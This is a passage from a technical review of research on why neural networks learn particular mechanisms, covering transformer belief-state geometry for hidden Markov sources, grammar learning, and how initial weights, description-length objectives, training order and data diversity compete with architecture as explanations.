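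Average sensitivity cannot explain which mechanism a network learns, because it is a property of the function and is the same however the function is computed. Program length comes closer to explaining this, because it predicts a particular sequence of operations that we can look for in a trained network. All ten networks that Huang and colleagues trained on majority gave the same program. But other tasks have several suitable programs, and nine networks trained to copy strings backwards gave four different ones.

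A theory that predicts only whether transformers can learn to sort does not explain which solution a particular network will learn, as the experiments of Gatmiry and colleagues show. They trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 numbers. When they removed the second attention layer, some networks still sorted perfectly, while others failed on almost every list. Only the networks that needed both attention layers generalised to longer lists. The simpler, one-layer solution failed on consecutive numbers, which are rare in short lists but common in long ones. When the task was to find the smallest number, however, the simpler solution generalised better.

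Huang and colleagues' single-layer networks generalised on sorting in all ten runs. They were trained on lists of up to 50 numbers between 1 and 150. Such lists often contain consecutive numbers, so the data probably ruled out the solution that fails on lists with consecutive numbers.

The program theory predicts that a network will fail on long strings if the task has no short program, but not how the network handles the lengths it was trained on. Composing permutations of three objects has no C-RASP program because it includes parity as a special case, so the theory predicts that Li and colleagues' transformers would fail on longer sequences. It does not predict that they would use a scan on shorter ones.

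## How attention alters the updating of beliefs about hidden states

A theory of an architecture can predict both which tasks a network learns and how it arranges its activations. The clearest case is a network that predicts the output of a random source. Probability theory determines what a good predictor must track, and the formula for attention limits how a transformer can compute it.

### Hidden Markov models

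A hidden Markov model is a finite automaton that moves at random. At each step it emits a symbol and either changes state or stays where it is, with fixed probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the symbols but not the states. The symbols a deterministic automaton has read determine its state exactly, but the output of a hidden Markov model only makes some states more probable than others. The resulting probability distribution over the hidden states is the observer's belief state, which summarises everything in the past symbols that helps predict later ones.

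Most of the experiments use a family of sources called Mess3, with three states and the symbols A, B and C. The source moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$ and stays in the same state with probability $1 - 2x$. It then emits a symbol, which is the one belonging to its current state with probability $\alpha$ and each of the other two with probability $(1-\alpha)/2$.

Let $T^{(z)}$ be the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the source, starting in state $i$, moves to state $j$ and emits $z$. If the row vector $\eta$ is the current belief state, Bayes' rule gives the next one as

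$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(z)}}{\eta\, T^{(z)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. With $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, the symbols A and then B change the belief as follows:

| | A's state | B's state | C's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any symbol | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| After A | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| After the next move, before its symbol | 0.480 | 0.260 | 0.260 |
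| After B | 0.316 | 0.513 | 0.171 |

To get the last row, the observer multiplies 0.480, 0.260 and 0.260 by the chance of a B in each state (0.2, 0.6 and 0.2), then divides each product by the sum of all three.

Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each symbol's update maps the triangle into a region inside it, and the next symbol's update maps that region to a smaller one within the triangle. Over many sequences, the possible belief states of Mess3 therefore form a fractal, a pattern that contains ever smaller distorted copies of itself.

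### Belief states in a transformer

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to predict the next symbol of Mess3 sequences. They recorded its final activations, vectors of 64 numbers, for every possible input and used linear regression to map them to the correct belief states. A two-dimensional projection of the activations reproduced the fractal formed by the correct belief states.

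Regression on so many numbers might produce a spurious pattern, so the researchers ran several controls. A map fitted to 20 per cent of the data still worked on the other 80 per cent. When they assigned the belief states to the wrong inputs, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so the untrained architecture did not produce it.

In Mess3, however, contexts with similar belief states also have similar next-symbol probabilities, so the network might have been representing only its next-symbol predictions. Testing this requires a source in which different belief states give the same next-symbol prediction. One such source repeats 0, 1 and a random digit. An observer who starts in the middle of the output and sees 01 knows that a random digit comes next. If the observer sees 10 instead, the next digit is equally likely to be the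 fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next digit therefore has even odds in both contexts, but the belief states lead to different predictions for the digit after it. After 01, that digit is certain to be 0. After 10, it is 1 if the next digit is the fixed 0, and random if the next digit is the fixed 1.

Shai and colleagues tested a more complicated source of this kind, with 36 belief states, which emits two random bits and then 1 if they differ or 0 if they match. Distances between the correct belief states accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in distances between the network's versions of them, while distances between next-symbol predictions accounted for only 31 per cent. But the regression recovered the whole geometry only from the activations of all layers together, and the final layer represented it poorly.

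A recurrent network could not spread its belief out in this way, because its state after each symbol has to carry everything it will need later. A transformer can attend to earlier positions, so its final layer only has to produce the next prediction and can drop distinctions that matter only for later ones.

The representation of the belief states need not have been linear either. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights, which predicts the two-bit source perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Saurez and colleagues use a linear output layer to explain linear features, but such a layer was not enough to guarantee a linear representation here. The experiment also did not test whether the network uses the belief state.

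### The same geometry in recurrent networks

This geometry does not seem to require attention, since recurrent networks have it too. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) compared transformers with recurrent networks, including LSTMs, and found that each represented the belief states of Mess3, while networks with random weights did not.

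The other sources made the test harder. No hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate the second source, but a model with a single qubit, the basic unit of quantum memory, can. No finite quantum model can generate the third. For both sources, a short vector of ordinary numbers still contains everything needed for prediction, though it can't be read as probabilities of mutually exclusive states. Multiplying the vector by the matrix for the latest symbol and rescaling the result gives the next vector. The networks, which run on ordinary computers, represented these vectors more accurately than they represented the beliefs of a finite hidden Markov model that approximates the source.

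A recurrent network could plausibly do this, since Bayes' rule and the network's own update both compute a new state from an old state and a new symbol. Hu, Liu and Jin (2024) prove in *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs* that a one-layer recurrent network can track a source's belief states without error if the source moves between states deterministically. The network's width only has to grow in proportion to the number of states times the number of symbols. The theorem does not cover Mess3, which moves between states randomly.

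Riechers and colleagues call the geometry universal across architectures, but their test pools the activations of all layers and allows any linear map, so two networks can both pass while storing the belief in different places and computing it in different ways. The result still suggests that the source, more than the architecture, determines which information a well-trained predictor represents.

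### The sum that attention can compute

A transformer has to compute these belief states without a state that it updates symbol by symbol. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out what the first attention layer can contribute. Attention adds up one vector from each earlier position. In the first layer, each vector can depend on the symbol at its own position but not on the symbols around it. The layer can therefore take account of each symbol separately, but it cannot treat a B differently because an A came before it.

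Let $\pi$ be the belief before any symbol, and let $b_z$ be the belief after seeing only the symbol $z$:

$$b_z = \frac{\pi T^{(z)}}{\pi T^{(z)} \mathbf{1}}$$

If $T$ is the matrix of moves between hidden states, regardless of the symbol, then $b_z T^n$ is what a symbol seen $n$ steps ago implies about the present state. The constrained belief at position $d$ adds up the resulting corrections to $\pi$:

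$$r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \left( b_{z_s} T^{\,d-s} - \pi \right)$$

For Mess3, this simplifies. The matrix $T$ equals $(1-3x)$ times the identity matrix plus $x$ times a matrix of ones. A correction's three components add up to zero, so the matrix of ones has no effect on it, and each step just multiplies the correction by $1-3x$:

$$r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d} (1-3x)^{d-s} \left( b_{z_s} - \pi \right)$$

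With $x = 0.15$ the factor is 0.55. In the example, A first gives a correction of (0.267, −0.133, −0.133), which shrinks to (0.147, −0.073, −0.073) by the time B arrives. B adds (−0.133, 0.267, −0.133). The two methods then compare as follows:

| After A, B | A's state | B's state | C's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full updating | 0.316 | 0.513 | 0.171 |
| Constrained sum | 0.347 | 0.527 | 0.127 |

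The chance that the next symbol is another B is 37.3 per cent in the first row and 37.6 per cent in the second. A network's accuracy would hardly show which of the two it had computed, but the points are in visibly different places in the triangle.

The gap between the sum and full updating grows when evidence repeats. After a long run of A's, full updating levels off at a probability of about 0.82 for A's state, because each further A adds less information. The sum keeps adding the same correction and reaches about 0.93. With a more persistent source, the sum stops being a probability distribution. At $x = 0.05$, three A's give A's state a "probability" of 1.02 and each other state a slightly negative one.

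### Before and after the feed-forward network

The simplified sum has the same form as attention, with a weight that depends on distance and a vector that depends on the symbol, which leads to several predictions about a trained network. The attention a symbol receives from later positions should be multiplied by $1-3x$ with each step of distance, whatever the symbols are. Value vectors of the same symbol should be parallel, and those of the three symbols should point towards the corners of a triangle. The input embeddings, which represent the symbols before attention, should lie along the same directions.

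Piotrowski and colleagues checked these predictions in transformers with one attention layer followed by one feed-forward network. They trained one for each combination of $x$ and $\alpha$ and recorded its activations on every sequence of up to ten symbols. At $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, the attention weights decayed at the predicted rate, and the value vectors formed the triangle. The first position received more attention than the formula for later positions gives, but its value vector was correspondingly shorter. The embeddings at the first two positions pointed the opposite way from what the theory predicts, and the paper doesn't explain why.

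After attention, the activations formed a fractal that matched the constrained sum and looked quite different from the full belief states. They matched the full belief states after the feed-forward network. This network works on each position separately, so it must turn the sum into approximately the right belief without more information from other positions. Piotrowski and colleagues describe this step as a continuous stretching and compressing of the triangle, but did not work out how the network computes it.

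The best evidence that architecture matters comes from sources with $x$ above 1/3. At $x = 0.5$ the source never stays in the same state, so evidence that it was in A's state one step ago is also evidence that it is not there now. The factor $1-3x$ is then −0.5, so a symbol's correction changes sign at every step. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head cannot produce this pattern. In the experiments, one-head transformers predicted less accurately and represented the geometry incompletely, while two heads were enough. Their value vectors pointed in opposite directions, so one head supplied the positive corrections and the other the negative ones. Linear recurrent networks with only non-negative multipliers have similar difficulty with parity.

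Here the theory predicted both the failure and the remedy, and the experimenters changed only the number of heads. A still narrower test would be to allow negative attention weights and check whether one head is then enough.

Together with the results on recurrent networks, these findings support the view that the source and the prediction task largely determine the final representation, while the architecture determines the intermediate steps that lead to it. The two-bit source was an exception, because the transformer's final layer did not contain a complete belief state even though the task was the same next-symbol prediction.

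The evidence is also narrow. The constrained sum fits best when $\alpha$ is between 0.2 and 0.6, and the deviations grow outside that range. The detailed theory covers only one-layer transformers and one family of three-state sources. In deeper networks, the vectors that later attention layers add up already contain information from other positions, so the constraint no longer applies in this form. The published comparisons also do not follow recurrent networks step by step to check whether they apply Bayes' rule at each symbol. Simplex, the research organisation behind much of this work, thinks that the training data largely determine behaviour and representations on familiar inputs, and that architecture matters more on unfamiliar ones. The large differences in length generalisation would fit this view, but Simplex presents it as a direction for future research.

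### Beliefs about separate parts

Realistic sources have too many hidden states for a network to represent a probability for each. If a source consists of two independent parts with three states each, a full belief state over the nine joint states needs eight numbers, since the probabilities sum to one. Separate beliefs about the two parts need only two numbers each, four in total, and multiplying the separate probabilities gives the joint ones. This factored form is exact as long as the parts remain independent given the symbols seen.

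In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five such parts into one source. At each step the five outputs determined one of 432 symbols, and nothing in the data marked which outputs a symbol stood for. The joint belief takes 242 dimensions to represent, and the factored one takes 10. After training, 11 dimensions explained 95 per cent of the variance in a transformer's activations, whereas the joint form would have needed 135. The transformer also represented the parts in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The main networks had a width of 120, too small for the joint form, but networks of width 480 gave similar results, so lack of room does not explain the factoring.

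The researchers then made the factored form inaccurate by replacing some symbols with random ones. A genuine symbol carries information about all five parts and a random one about none, but the observer can't tell them apart, so its beliefs about the parts become correlated. At every noise level, the transformers still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. When a fifth of the symbols were random, they stayed near ten. With more noise, they later used more dimensions and their predictions improved.

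Shai and colleagues interpret this as an inductive bias towards factoring, even when it reduces accuracy. That is plausible, but the early stage may instead occur because gradient descent learns the largest improvements first, and separate beliefs about the parts could provide most of those improvements. The bias is probably not specific to attention. Simple recurrent networks and LSTMs also came closer to the factored form than to the joint one, though the match became less clear as the networks got wider.

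*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of random automata in which each one's output is the other's input. It proves that an observer's beliefs about the two automata stay separate if the observer sees both outputs and the initial beliefs are independent. For one pair, linear probes recovered both beliefs almost perfectly from a trained transformer. Activation patching then showed that the network uses them. The researchers replaced the belief about one automaton with the belief from a different sequence and left the other alone. The output moved about 98 per cent of the way to the prediction that Bayes' rule gives for the altered pair of beliefs. This provides the evidence of use that the original regression lacked, although patching did not work well for every source they tried.

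When up to five automata passed symbols around a ring, the number of dimensions the network used grew in proportion to the number of automata. For five automata, the factored belief has at most 40 dimensions, while the joint belief has 59,048.

In another experiment, Ehrlich and colleagues hid the outputs of one automaton in a pair. An observer's beliefs about the two automata then become entangled, and an exact calculation shows that representing them takes about 22 dimensions instead of 8. Transformers trained on the complete sequences needed 16 dimensions on average to explain 95 per cent of the variance in their activations, and those trained on the reduced sequences needed 27. So with the architecture held fixed, removing information from the data made the representation more complex. Theory doesn't determine which factored form to expect, because every joint source can be written as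 a feedback loop and some sources have several such descriptions. Ehrlich and colleagues leave open which one a transformer tends to learn.

### Inside–outside computation for grammars

In a context-free language, the hidden variables form a tree. A probabilistic grammar starts from one symbol and replaces it with two or three others, chosen at random from fixed rules, then does the same to each of those until it reaches the symbols of the string. Someone who sees only the string has to infer the tree. The standard method, the inside–outside algorithm, makes two passes. The inside pass works upwards and computes, for every stretch of the string and every hidden symbol $z$,

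$$\Pr(\text{the symbols in the stretch} \mid z)$$

The outside pass works downwards from the top of the tree and computes

$$\Pr(\text{all symbols outside the stretch, and } z \text{ in its place})$$

For a stretch that consists of one missing symbol, the second quantity gives the best possible prediction of that symbol.

Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained transformers to predict the last symbol of strings from a random grammar with three levels of rules. The strings had 8 to 27 symbols, and their trees could take 1,872 shapes. The test used only the shape in which every rule produces three symbols. This shape occurs about once in 8,000 training strings, so success required more than remembering familiar shapes.

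The networks' loss fell in stages that matched calculated values. At first they used only the two symbols before the missing one. A final abc can come from one rule with three outputs, or from a rule that produces bc after a string that happens to end in a. A network that can't distinguish these cases should have a loss of about 1.21, compared with 0.69 for one that can identify the shape of the tree. The transformers stayed near the higher value until a linear probe could identify the hidden symbol above the preceding group of three. The loss dropped again as the hidden symbol above the group before that became identifiable, and a last time as a symbol one level higher in the tree did.

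In networks of 6 and 12 layers, the probe could read the highest of these hidden symbols from about the middle layer onwards. The second half of the network then gradually improved the prediction of the missing symbol. Parley interprets the two halves as the inside and outside passes. The order fits this interpretation, but probes can't show that the network computes the algorithm's probabilities, and the experiments did not intervene on the activations. It is also odd that a 12-layer network takes about six layers to finish the first pass if six are enough for both.

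Depth was a limit here too. Three-layer transformers did not reach the best possible loss on the mixed trees, even when Parley made them wider, trained them for much longer and tried other optimiser settings. He conjectures that the minimum depth is one layer more than the number of levels in the grammar. When every training string had the same tree shape, three layers were enough, and the network was organised differently. A probe on the first layer's output could predict the last symbol as well as one level of rules allows, and each further layer added another level. There was no separate outside pass, because a fixed tree shape leaves no false groupings to correct.

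## Initial weights, objectives and data as rival explanations

Parley's transformers learned something different when every tree had the same shape, so architecture alone doesn't determine what a network learns. Stronger evidence against the architectural account would be very different architectures learning the same thing once some other factor was right. Some researchers have claimed that this happens with the right initial weights or the right data, and others have argued that the training objective or gradient descent matters more than the architecture.

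### Meta-learned initial weights

Training usually starts from small random weights. Bencomo and colleagues instead searched for starting weights that suit a whole family of tasks. They did this separately for LSTMs, transformers, convolutional networks and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain stacks of fully connected layers. In the method, called Meta-SGD, a network with starting weights $\theta$ takes one step on a few examples of a task:

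$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \odot \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta)$$

An outer loop then measures the error of $\theta'$ on other examples of the same task and adjusts $\theta$ and $\alpha$ to reduce this error across many tasks. Because $\alpha$ gives every weight its own step size and direction, the method tunes the learning rule as well as the starting point, and the experiment can't separate their contributions.

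Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained 430 networks on three kinds of task. In concept learning, the network sees a few objects with four features, such as colour and size, and has to work out which combination of features a hidden rule requires. In modular arithmetic, it sees noisy values of $x \bmod m$ and has to infer the function. The third task is to recognise 20 handwritten characters from five examples of each. These are the results when all inputs are images:

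| Task | Starting weights | MLP | Convolutional | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts from 5 examples, accuracy | random, 200 steps | 63.5% | 71.7% | 71.5% | 71.6% |
| | meta-learned, 1 step | 82.3% | 84.2% | 84.9% | 85.8% |
| Remainders from 20 examples, squared error | random, 10 steps | 35.1 | 35.4 | 12.6 | 8.8 |
| | meta-learned, 1 step | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Characters, accuracy | random, 200 steps | 28.5% | 73.6% | 8.3% | 11.9% |
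| | meta-learned, 1 step | 75.3% | 94.9% | 26.0% | 89.6% |

Meta-learning nearly removed the differences on concepts and greatly reduced them on remainders. On characters, the transformer almost caught up with the convolutional network, but the LSTM remained far behind. Architectures that did well from random weights also tended to benefit more from meta-learning.

The table's results for remainders come from networks meta-trained on odd moduli and tested on even ones in the same range. When meta-training used moduli up to 20 and testing used 21 to 40, every architecture failed, with squared errors above 50. Meta-learning could even increase the error. An LSTM that received the numbers as bits and was given all 100 values had an error of 113 from meta-learned weights, compared with 22 after ten steps from random ones. Plots for one LSTM show it fitting curves like those from meta-training,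 even though they clearly didn't match the examples it was given.

Architecture also mattered again when the character task differed more from the meta-training tasks. After meta-training on ancient alphabets only, the convolutional network still scored 89.8 per cent on new alphabets, but the transformer dropped to 55.4 per cent. The gap between them was 34 points, compared with about five after meta-training on the full set of alphabets.

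Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture is a weak constraint compared with initial weights, except where a network has to generalise far beyond its earlier tasks. This exception covers much of the evidence from formal languages, where networks train on short strings and are tested on much longer ones. None of the paper's three tasks tests longer inputs. The meta-learned weights also contain information from thousands of related tasks, so they are partly an effect of data. Training on parity similarly steered transformers towards one of two permutation algorithms. The experiment still limits the architectural account, because comparing randomly initialised networks tests each architecture together with its usual starting weights, and the ranking may not hold for other weights.

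### Minimum description length

A network can lower the usual training objective by memorising accidents of its sample. Practitioners often discourage this by adding a penalty, or regulariser, on the size of the weights. $L_1$ regularisation penalises the sum of their absolute values and $L_2$ the sum of their squares. The minimum description length (MDL) principle penalises the information in the network instead. It minimises

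$$|H| + |D : H|, \qquad |D : H| = -\sum_{i,t} \log_2 q(c_{it})$$

where $q(c_{it})$ is the probability the network gives to the correct symbol at position $t$ of string $i$. $|H|$ is the number of bits needed to write down the network, and $|D:H|$ is the number needed to write down the data with the network's help.

*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) counts the bits needed to encode every unit, connection and weight, with each weight written as a fraction. The weight 0.1 takes few bits because it is 1/10, while 0.02234 takes more because it is 1117/50,000. $L_1$ and $L_2$ would penalise the second weight less because it is smaller. But a small, very precise weight can hold a lot of memorised data, which these penalties don't measure.

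The experiments used recurrent networks with freely arranged units and connections. For each language, Abudy and colleagues started from a perfect network, whose predictions matched the true probabilities. They built some of these networks by hand and took others from earlier searches. A genetic algorithm then made random changes to copies of the networks and kept the copies that scored better on the chosen objective. (Gradient descent can't minimise this $|H|$, which changes in jumps.) In one version the algorithm could change the structure, and in another only the weights. The table shows how far the final network's test loss was above the best possible:

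| Objective | $a^n b^n$, free structure | $a^n b^n$, fixed structure | Dyck-2, free structure | Dyck-2, fixed structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| $L_1$ | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.1% | 2.8% |
| $L_2$ | 11.4% | 0.1% | 21.3% | 11.2% |
| No regulariser, size limit only | 13.0% | 0.2% | 12.5% | 19.5% |

For $a^n b^n$, the network stayed at its original 139 bits under the description length objective, but grew to between 430 and 600 bits under the others when its structure could change. Those larger networks gave zero probability to some correct symbols, so their real loss was infinite. The percentages were calculated by replacing the zeros with a tiny probability. On Dyck-2, the networks trained without description length clearly overfitted, since they fitted the training sample 5 to 6 per cent better than the true grammar.

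However, minimising description length did not always preserve the perfect solution. With free structure on Dyck-2, it cut the network from 579 bits to 327 but made its predictions slightly worse. The total for network and training data fell from about 2,701 bits to 2,457, so the imperfect network scored better on the objective for this sample. The Dyck-2 test is also easier than it sounds, because its strings had at most ten symbols and therefore at most five levels of nesting.

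Gradient descent also moved networks away from perfect starting weights, though often not far. On $a^n b^n$, the loss ended 0.2 to 0.5 per cent above the optimum. On Dyck-1, it started 0.8 per cent above the optimum and ended 1.0 per cent above without a regulariser, 5.0 with $L_1$ and 4.4 with $L_2$. Abudy and colleagues tried only one strength for each penalty and list a single random seed. They also cite *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024), which found that for LSTMs on $a^n b^n$, the correct solution was a minimum under description length but not under $L_1$ or $L_2$.

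Abudy and colleagues argue that when a network can express a language but fails to learn it, the objective is the cause. Their experiments support this for overfitting, but the architecture also matters. With the structure fixed, every objective stayed within 0.2 per cent of the optimum on $a^n b^n$, so limiting the architecture worked about as well as changing the objective. For Dyck-2, the search space included units that multiply, round down or compute remainders modulo 3, because the perfect network needed them. A stack built from tanh units would probably take many more bits to describe. Description length therefore depends on which units are available, just as the length of a RASP program depends on what counts as one operation.

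Starting training from a perfect solution also shows only whether the objective preserves that solution, not whether training would find it. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021) gives more direct evidence of what training finds. Its networks learned $a^n b^n$, $a^n b^n c^n$ and addition, and were small enough for the researchers to prove many of them correct on every input. But according to Abudy and colleagues, the same approach failed on Dyck-2 because the search did not find a good network.

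### Description length and parity in transformers

In principle, a description length objective could make architecture almost irrelevant. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) builds on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Suppose a family of models can compute anything a computer can, and its prior gives each function a description about as long as its shortest program. Then the shortest total description of any dataset is the same length as in every other such family, up to a constant. The constant doesn't depend on the data, but it may be large compared with a small dataset. Shaw and colleagues prove that transformers can approach this ideal as they gain layers and room for longer inputs.

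They also constructed a version that gradient descent can minimise. Each weight has a probability distribution instead of a fixed value, and the cost is the divergence between this distribution and a prior shared by many weights. A weight is cheap if its exact value does not matter or if it lies near one of a few common values. Shaw and colleagues then trained transformers on parity and tested them on longer strings:

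| Starting weights | Objective | Cost of the weights | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | usual | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | description length | 2,800,000 bits | 100% | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | description length | 870 bits | 100% | 100% |

The objective strongly favours the solution that works at every length, since its weights take over 3,000 times fewer bits to encode. Training from random weights still didn't find it. Shaw and colleagues looked for the reason in a smaller network that only had to copy its input. In that network, the prior collapsed to a single peak, whereas the low-bit solution needs several common values for the weights. So a better objective does little to make parity easier for transformers, at least with present optimisers. The experiment doesn't test whether LSTMs would do better with the same objective.

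### Simplicity in random networks

Gradient descent may have its own preference for simple functions, or it may merely find functions that are already common among possible weights. Guillermo Valle-Pérez and co-authors argued for the second view in 2018. Let $P(f)$ be the probability that a network with random weights computes the function $f$. If training amounts to picking at random from the weights that fit a training set $S$, the chance that it ends at $f$ is

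$$P(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{\sum_{g \text{ fits } S} P(g)}$$

for any $f$ that fits. A function that is a thousand times more common among random networks is then a thousand times more likely to be the result. On this view, the bias comes from the architecture and the distribution of starting weights. The low sensitivity of untrained transformers is evidence of the same kind.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, take this side, citing earlier work on untrained networks. They attribute much of the bias to one component, the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. To test its importance, they learn a new activation function for each dataset. An inner loop trains a fresh network with the current function, and an outer loop adjusts the function to improve accuracy on held-out data. The function is a line through about 50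 adjustable points, so it can have almost any shape.

Searching for a better activation function improved image classification very little. When the search started from a ReLU, it ended close to the GELU, which many networks already use. But when the network had to predict the class of the same images as a number, the learned activation functions improved accuracy, and the resulting networks computed more complex functions. Learned activation functions also closed the gap with decision trees on 16 tabular datasets, and they could eliminate the delay before networks generalize in grokking.

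These results favour architecture over gradient descent as the source of the simplicity bias, because changing one function inside the network changed the solutions that similar training produced. Gradient descent may still contribute. The equation for $P(f \mid S)$ treats training as a random draw, while a real optimiser follows a path and may never reach a solution that fits, or may favour solutions near its start. The outer loop also used information about each dataset, just as meta-learning did for initial weights. Much the same knowledge can evidently be put into either the weights or the architecture, which makes it harder to say which of them contains the bias.

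### The order in which layers learn

Gradient descent clearly does matter when it determines whether a network learns a language at all. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, study a very simple language, the set of strings that contain a particular target symbol. The learner doesn't know the target in advance. Their transformer has one attention head and a linear output layer:

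$$f(w) = \sum_i u_i\, \gamma_i(w) - 1, \qquad \gamma_i(w) = \frac{C_i(w)\, e^{a_i}}{\sum_j C_j(w)\, e^{a_j}}$$

$C_i(w)$ is the number of times symbol $i$ occurs in the string $w$, and $\gamma_i(w)$ is the share of attention it receives. Training adjusts the attention scores $a_i$ and the output weights $u_i$. The network solves the task if the target has output weight 2, every other symbol has output weight 0, and the target receives nearly all the attention whenever it occurs. The output is then close to 1 for strings with the target and exactly −1 for the rest.

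When Han and Ghoshdastidar trained both layers together, the output weights separated first and the attention scores followed. The gradient for the attention scores explains why:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i} = \gamma_i(w) \Big( u_i - \sum_j u_j\, \gamma_j(w) \Big)$$

If all output weights are equal, the bracket is zero and the gradient does not change the attention. If they differ at random, the attention may move towards the wrong symbol. The gradient reliably directs attention to the target only once the output weights have begun to favour it.

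Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that a single output step, a single attention step and further output training are enough to learn the language. Starting from uniform attention, taking the attention step first fails for at least one target symbol, however long the output layer then trains. Experiments with 50 random seeds agree. The table also includes Even Pairs (first and last symbols match):

| Training plan | Contains the target, accuracy | Even Pairs, accuracy |
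|---|---|---|
| Both layers together | 100% | 100% |
| Attention only | 50% | 51% |
| Output only | 86% | 50% |
| One attention step, then output | 76% | 50% |
| One output step, one attention step, then output | 100% | 100% |

The architecture, data and error measure were the same for each language, so the difference in results came from the training plan alone. However, the plans that fail are artificial, because ordinary training updates both layers at every step and succeeds. The order also depends on the architecture, since the output weights multiply the attention shares. On a task that required two target symbols, Han and Ghoshdastidar used four heads, and training only the attention reached 94 per cent accuracy, about the same as the three-phase plan. They suggest that some heads had random output weights that already favoured a target. The order in which layers are trained may therefore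 matter less in a wider network.

This theory describes how a transformer reaches a solution but doesn't explain why it reaches that solution rather than another. It complements the architectural account by explaining why a language that one attention head can express may still take a long time to learn.

### Data diversity and symbolic mechanisms

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) is the most direct challenge to architecture as an explanation. Its networks receive three symbols in the pattern ABA or ABB, then two new symbols, and have to complete the second group in the same pattern. After "cat dog cat, pen cup" the answer is "pen", and after "cat dog dog, pen cup" it is "cup". The real inputs are arbitrary tokens chosen afresh for each prompt, so the network has to compare positions to identify the rule.

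Li and Webb first trained transformers with GPT-2 Small's 12-layer architecture. Some attention heads in an early layer identified whether the third token repeated the first or the second, and their output was much the same whatever the tokens were. Li and Webb call this a symbolic mechanism because it represents a token's role separately from its identity.

To measure it, they averaged the activations at the third token over many ABA prompts and over matching ABB prompts. On a new ABA prompt, they subtracted the ABA average and added the ABB one in every layer. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network then gave the answer for the other rule. The results are averages over three to five random seeds:

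| Factor | Setting | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary size | 50 tokens | 0% |
| | 100 tokens | 5% |
| | 500 or more | close to 100% |
| Tokens that always had the same role in training | none | 98% |
| | all | close to 0% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% |
| | 10 | 95% |
| Architecture, with 10,000 tokens | standard transformer | 100% |
| | separate feed-forward weights at each position | 100% |
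| | same matrix for queries, keys and values | 100% |
| | small network in place of the dot product in attention | about 90% |
| | MLP without attention | 100% |

When every token had a fixed role in training, the networks still gave correct answers on prompts of the same kind, which they could do by memorizing which tokens served as A and which as B. When Li and Webb reversed the roles, networks trained with a small vocabulary failed, but both transformers and MLPs trained with a large vocabulary passed. A second task, matching names with attributes, gave similar results.

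Li and Webb conclude that the diversity of the data, rather than architecture, is the main cause of symbolic mechanisms. The experiment refutes the claim that a network needs attention to represent these roles, but the wider conclusion about data diversity is less secure.

The architectural comparison used only the largest vocabulary, where the standard transformer was already at 100 per cent. A task can't reveal differences between architectures if they can all solve it and the data push them all towards the same solution. If Butoi and colleagues had compared only their best networks on strings that begin with 1, for example, they would have missed the transformer's failure on parity. A better test of Li and Webb's conclusion would compare the architectures with 50 or 100 tokens, where the standard transformer does not develop the mechanism at once.

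One comparison of architectures used 50 tokens. When accuracy first converged, the 12-layer transformer had a flip rate of 0 per cent, while a transformer with two layers and much narrower vectors had a flip rate of 96 per cent. Li and Webb suggest that the smaller network lacked the capacity for the statistical solution that the larger one learned first. After much longer training, the larger network also developed the mechanism. In this case, both the data and the size of the network affected when the mechanism appeared.

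The inputs also had a fixed length of five tokens, so the task excludes differences in length generalisation between recurrent networks and transformers. An MLP has separate weights for every position and can't process strings longer than its input layer. Even with fixed-length inputs, the MLP needed about 40,000 training steps to reach the accuracy that the transformer reached in 20,000.

Finally, networks with the same flip rate may use different mechanisms, because this test, like activation patching, does not show how a network arrived at its representation of the rule. Li and Webb changed the activations at one position in the transformer, but had to change the whole hidden vector in the MLP, which is a less specific test. They acknowledge they don't know how the MLP implements the mechanism. The effect of the number of rules is also uncertain, because the ten rules used five-symbol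 patterns and the two original rules used three-symbol patterns.

### Grammar sparsity

Data can also change the order in which a transformer learns the levels of a grammar. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026), in *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of four symbols. A random grammar generates each string as a small tree. The root produces two hidden symbols, and each of these produces two visible ones. The probability that symbol $a$ produces the pair $bc$ is

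$$Q_a(b, c) = \frac{e^{\beta E_{abc}}}{\sum_{b', c'} e^{\beta E_{ab'c'}}}$$

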